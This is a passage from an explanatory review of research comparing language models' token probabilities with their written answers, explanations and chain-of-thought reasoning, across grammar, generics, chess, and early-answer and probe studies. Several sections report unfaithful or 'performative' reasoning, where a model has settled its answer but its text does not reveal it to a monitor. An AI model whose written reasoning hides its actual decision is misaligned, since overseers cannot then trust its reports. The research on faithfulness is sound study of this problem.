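Linguists use such comparisons to study what models have learned about grammar. For example, they compare the probabilities a model gives to "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The sentences differ in one word, so if the model consistently gives the correct version a higher probability across many such pairs, that is evidence that it has learned subject–verb agreement, even if it can't state the rule.

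*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared this method with asking models about the same sentences. It tested three Flan-T5 models with 80 million to 3 billion parameters and three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. In one task, the models predicted the last word of a sentence. In another, they chose between a plausible and an implausible ending, such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". The other two tasks tested grammar, one with single sentences and the other with pairs. For each task, Hu and Levy measured the probabilities directly and then used three prompts that asked for a judgment, such as "What word is most likely to come next?"

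Measuring token probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. A small test in Mandarin was a clear exception. GPT-3.5 preferred the better sentence of a pair 60% of the time by direct measurement and 80% of the time when asked. Direct measurement and prompting agreed closely for some tasks and prompts, but the correlation weakened as the task became less like predicting the next word and as the prompt became less like a direct measurement.

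Hu and Levy assume that a model reporting its predictions perfectly would give the next word the same probabilities with and without the question. If response probabilities are not beliefs, this assumption is wrong, because the question calls for a single best guess. That could explain some of the disagreement on word prediction. It explains less of the disagreement on pairs, since putting more probability on the likelier option doesn't change which option is likelier.

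Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, suggest another reason for the gap. To answer a question about a sentence, a model has to know the grammar, understand the question and follow the answer format. They found that the gap was largest in smaller models and those with less training, so results from 2023 models may overstate the problem for current ones.

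Even close agreement between a model's answers and its probabilities wouldn't prove that the model can consult those probabilities, because a similarly trained model would give similar answers. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, 2025) tested 21 open models to see whether a model's answers predicted its own probabilities better than a nearly identical model's answers did, and found no evidence of this. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) cautions that this is a null result, and points to other experiments in which models recognized their own text or learned to predict their own behaviour unusually well.

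### Written ratings and probable ratings

A simpler check compares the answer a model writes with the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (Abassy, Feng and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for generics, general statements such as "Mosquitoes carry malaria". Six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters rated 582 generics on seven questions, including how acceptable and how accurate each statement was.

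Qwen3-8B wrote its most probable rating for 95% to 99% of the statements, depending on the question. OLMo-3-7B did so for 97% when asked whether a statement claimed too much, but for only 58% when asked to rate how common a property was from 0 to 100.

Some of these mismatches arise because the model writes ratings one digit at a time. Suppose it gives the rating 80 a probability of 0.30, 90 a probability of 0.25 and 95 a probability of 0.20. If it always picks the most probable digit, it starts with 9, which has a probability of at least 0.45, and then writes 90, even though 80 is the most probable rating. Abassy and colleagues therefore treat the disagreement as an upper bound on how far a written rating departs from the model's judgment.

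They also measured the probability of the statements, for instance how likely "carry malaria" was after "Mosquitoes". On a smaller set of statements that people had rated, this probability correlated with people's acceptability ratings at 0.39 to 0.46, compared with 0.51 to 0.84 for the models' written ratings. Direct measurement probably did worse because the statements differ in every word, so their probabilities also reflect how common the words are and how often people write such things. Comparing probabilities is most informative when the two texts differ only in the feature under study.

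Neither kind of rating shows which factors a model uses, so Abassy and colleagues first had the models explain their ratings. Explanations for accepting a statement often contained words such as "correct" and "accurately", which suggested that factual accuracy mattered. The researchers then found a direction in each model's activations that corresponded to its accuracy ratings. They pushed the activations along this direction while the model processed the question about acceptability, and calculated an average rating from the probabilities of the possible answers.

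The average rating rose in all six models, by 0.59 to 2.50 points on a scale from −3 to +3. A push of the same size in a random direction changed the average by at most 0.11. When the changes were no larger than the natural differences between statements, accuracy still had a clear effect in five of the six models. A factor cited in the explanations therefore did influence the ratings, although this doesn't establish that any particular explanation was faithful.

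### Explanations and move probabilities in chess

Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, studied explanations in chess, where a program can list every legal move and judge how good each one is. In the main experiments, GPT-4.1-mini chose moves for 200 endgame puzzles and explained them briefly, with calculations or as a teacher would. Only about half of its moves were legal, and 8% matched the solution.

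The first test was whether a second model, called the decoder, could recover the move from the explanation. Parfenova removed direct mentions of the move and gave the decoder the rest of the explanation and the position. For instance, if an explanation says that a pawn should advance towards promotion, the decoder might work out that the move was e5 to e6. This tests whether the explanation contains information about the chosen move, not whether the move is good.

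As the decoder, GPT-4.1-mini recovered its own moves from 38% to 40% of the explanations and the correct moves from 6% to 9%. It may have recovered its own moves without relying on the explanations, since a model that sees the same position twice may choose the same move both times. Two other decoders recovered GPT-4.1-mini's moves only 6% to 10% of the time.

Parfenova ran further controls with these two decoders on 50 puzzles. The table gives the share of GPT-4.1-mini's moves that they recovered.

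| Shown to the decoder | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Position and masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and explanation from another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Position and unmasked explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

The masked explanations helped so little that the gain could be due to chance. In the first three rows, the decoders returned a readable move only 37% to 51% of the time, which lowers these figures. Still, the large increase in the last row shows that the decoders mostly relied on explicit mentions of the move.

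In the second test, Parfenova gave Qwen2.5-32B each position and scored every legal move by adding the log-probabilities of its tokens. With the position alone, the correct move ranked first in 16% to 18% of the puzzles. Adding masked explanations barely changed this share. Unmasked explanations raised the share of puzzles where GPT-4.1-mini's own move ranked first from 8–10% to 40–60%, but did not reliably improve the correct move's ranking.

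Explanations from other puzzles lowered the correct move's ranking. The share of cases in which it ranked in the top three fell by 16 percentage points after an irrelevant brief explanation and by 18 points after a calculation that was also irrelevant. Reasoning text can therefore shift an answer's probability even when it is unrelated to the question.

To see whether the two tests agreed, Parfenova grouped the explanations by how highly Mistral-7B ranked the correct move. Decoders recovered the move from 35% of the explanations when the correct move ranked first, 32% when it ranked second or third, 41% when it ranked fourth or fifth, and 30% when it ranked lower. She concludes that whether a move can be recovered from an explanation is only weakly related to the model's preference for it at the token level.

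This comparison can't settle whether explanations reflect preferences. The recovery rates appear to be for the moves GPT-4.1-mini chose, while the rankings are for the correct moves, which it rarely chose. The probabilities also came from a different model. A more direct test would measure the probability that the explaining model gave to the move it chose.

The explanations were also a poor sign of a correct move. In pawn endings, decoders recovered 55% of the moves when the explanation mentioned a typical theme, such as promotion, and 26% when it did not. But the moves were correct only 14% of the time with a typical theme and 11% without one. In rook endings, moves were correct less often when the explanation mentioned a typical theme (9%) than when it did not (14%).

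### Reading the answer partway through the reasoning

When a model reasons before answering, researchers can interrupt it to see which answer it would give at that point. They keep the first i sentences of the reasoning, end it there and ask for the answer. This gives

P(answer | question, r₁, …, rᵢ)

where r₁ to rᵢ are those sentences. With i = 0, the model answers without any reasoning. If an answer has a probability of 0.97 at the start and stays there, the written reasoning probably didn't decide it. If its probability rises from 0.20 to 0.95 over a few sentences, those sentences probably mattered.

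Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, did this after every sentence. The table gives the share of questions on which the model's answer never changed from the one it gave without reasoning.

| Model | Multiple choice | Numeric maths | Search query | Choice of tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 19.4% | 53.5% | 97.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.9% | 31.2% | 60.1% | 99.0% |
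| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 56.1% | 9.9% | 74.7% | 87.3% |

Reasoning changed most of the maths answers but almost none of the tool choices. Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B's answers changed on only 32% of questions overall. That average includes the tool choices and seems to ignore brief changes, since the figures in the table imply about 37%. On harder tests, including competition maths and graduate-level science, 32% to 67% of the reasoning came after the last change of answer.

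Reasoning can make an answer much more probable without changing which answer the model gives. Suppose option B has a probability of 0.40 before the reasoning and 0.98 afterwards, and no other option is ever more probable. The answer is B throughout, but the odds go from 3 to 2 against it to 49 to 1 in its favour.

*Concise-9B* (2026) reports the model's answer at every 2,048 tokens of its reasoning. On two sets of problems, the model settled on its final answer before its reasoning ended in 88% and 83% of cases. It settled on half of all its answers within the first 36% of the reasoning. The model usually stated its conclusion much later, so until then a reader of the text would have thought the question was still open.

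In contrast, *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that fewer than 4% of correct answers were available after the first reasoning step, and accuracy rose gradually with further steps. These findings are compatible, because a model may need several steps to work out an answer and still write many more after finding it. The study also found that a model given a finished chain of thought tends to copy the stated answer instead of following the steps again. A test that edits finished reasoning can therefore make the steps look unimportant even if the model needed them to find the answer.

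Early readings can also mislead. In an example from *Settle* (2026), Qwen3-4B gave the correct answer of 107° after 1,235 tokens but changed it later in the reasoning. Nobody could have known at that point whether the answer would last. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) nearly reached a wrong conclusion because a 1,024-token limit cut off some responses. At the lower limit, reasoning seemed to make the model commit to a wrong answer less often, but this benefit disappeared with a 4,096-token limit.

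### Probes and the difficulty of the question

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combined forced answers with probes that predicted the model's final answer from its activations. Another language model, the monitor, read the reasoning so far and reported whether it had reached an answer. If a probe can predict the final answer much earlier than the monitor can, the model's activations contain information about the answer that its text does not yet show.

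The researchers used MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU whose questions mostly require recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA. For each model, they measured the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy rose during the reasoning and how fast the monitor's did.

| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

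On the easier questions, the probes were accurate from the start, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On the harder ones, both started near chance, and for DeepSeek-R1 they improved together. GPT-OSS-120B still had a noticeable gap between the two, so even on harder questions the text doesn't always reveal the answer as early as the activations do. Difficulty also depends on the model. On MMLU-Redux, probes could predict the answers of large versions of DeepSeek-R1 earlier than those of the smallest.

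Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident but doesn't reveal it. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses to MMLU-Redux, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. Even in these responses, the reasoning may have been a check that happened to confirm the answer. Moments of reconsideration, sudden realization or backtracking were less than half as common in them as in the other responses, so these moments do seem to reflect uncertainty.

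The probes predict the model's final answer, whether it is right or wrong, so an answer settled early and with confidence can still be wrong. A successful probe also shows only that information is present in the activations, not that it affects the output (*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2026).

*Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that can decline to act, found no early decision. Three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision barely better than a classifier given only the text (an AUROC of at most 0.68, against 0.631). At the end, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.976. By then the model had written its reasons, and the probe may have been detecting information copied from them. Agreement between a late probe and an explanation is therefore weak evidence that the stated reason was there before the model wrote it.

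### What each signal can show about a single answer

In a single response, a token probability shows how strongly the model favours the answer given all the text before it, including its own reasoning, and an explanation gives a possible reason for the answer. Neither establishes what caused the answer, but they can be used together to find out.

Suppose the explanation for the camera match cites the model numbers. If hiding them leaves the probability at 0.95 but hiding the brand name lowers it to 0.40, the researcher has good reason to doubt the explanation. Without the explanation, though, the researcher would have had to guess which of many details to hide. A probability measures the model's preference even when there is no explanation, but an explanation's claim about what drove an answer needs a check of this kind.

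An explanation can help a reader check whether a high-probability answer is correct. A probability of 0.99 after a chain of thought may only mean that the answer follows from the reasoning. If one step gives 12 × 3 as 38, the reader can find the mistake however high the probability is. If the answer already had a probability of 0.98 before the reasoning, the written steps probably didn't decide it, though they may still be a sound argument for it. If it started at 0.20, the steps probably mattered, and an error in one of them is more likely to have produced a wrong answer.

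Users who can't see token probabilities can still change one detail of the question and ask again in a new conversation. This test is cruder because it misses effects too small to change the answer, and a single changed answer may be due to random sampling. Asking each version several times gives a rough estimate of how often the model chooses each answer.
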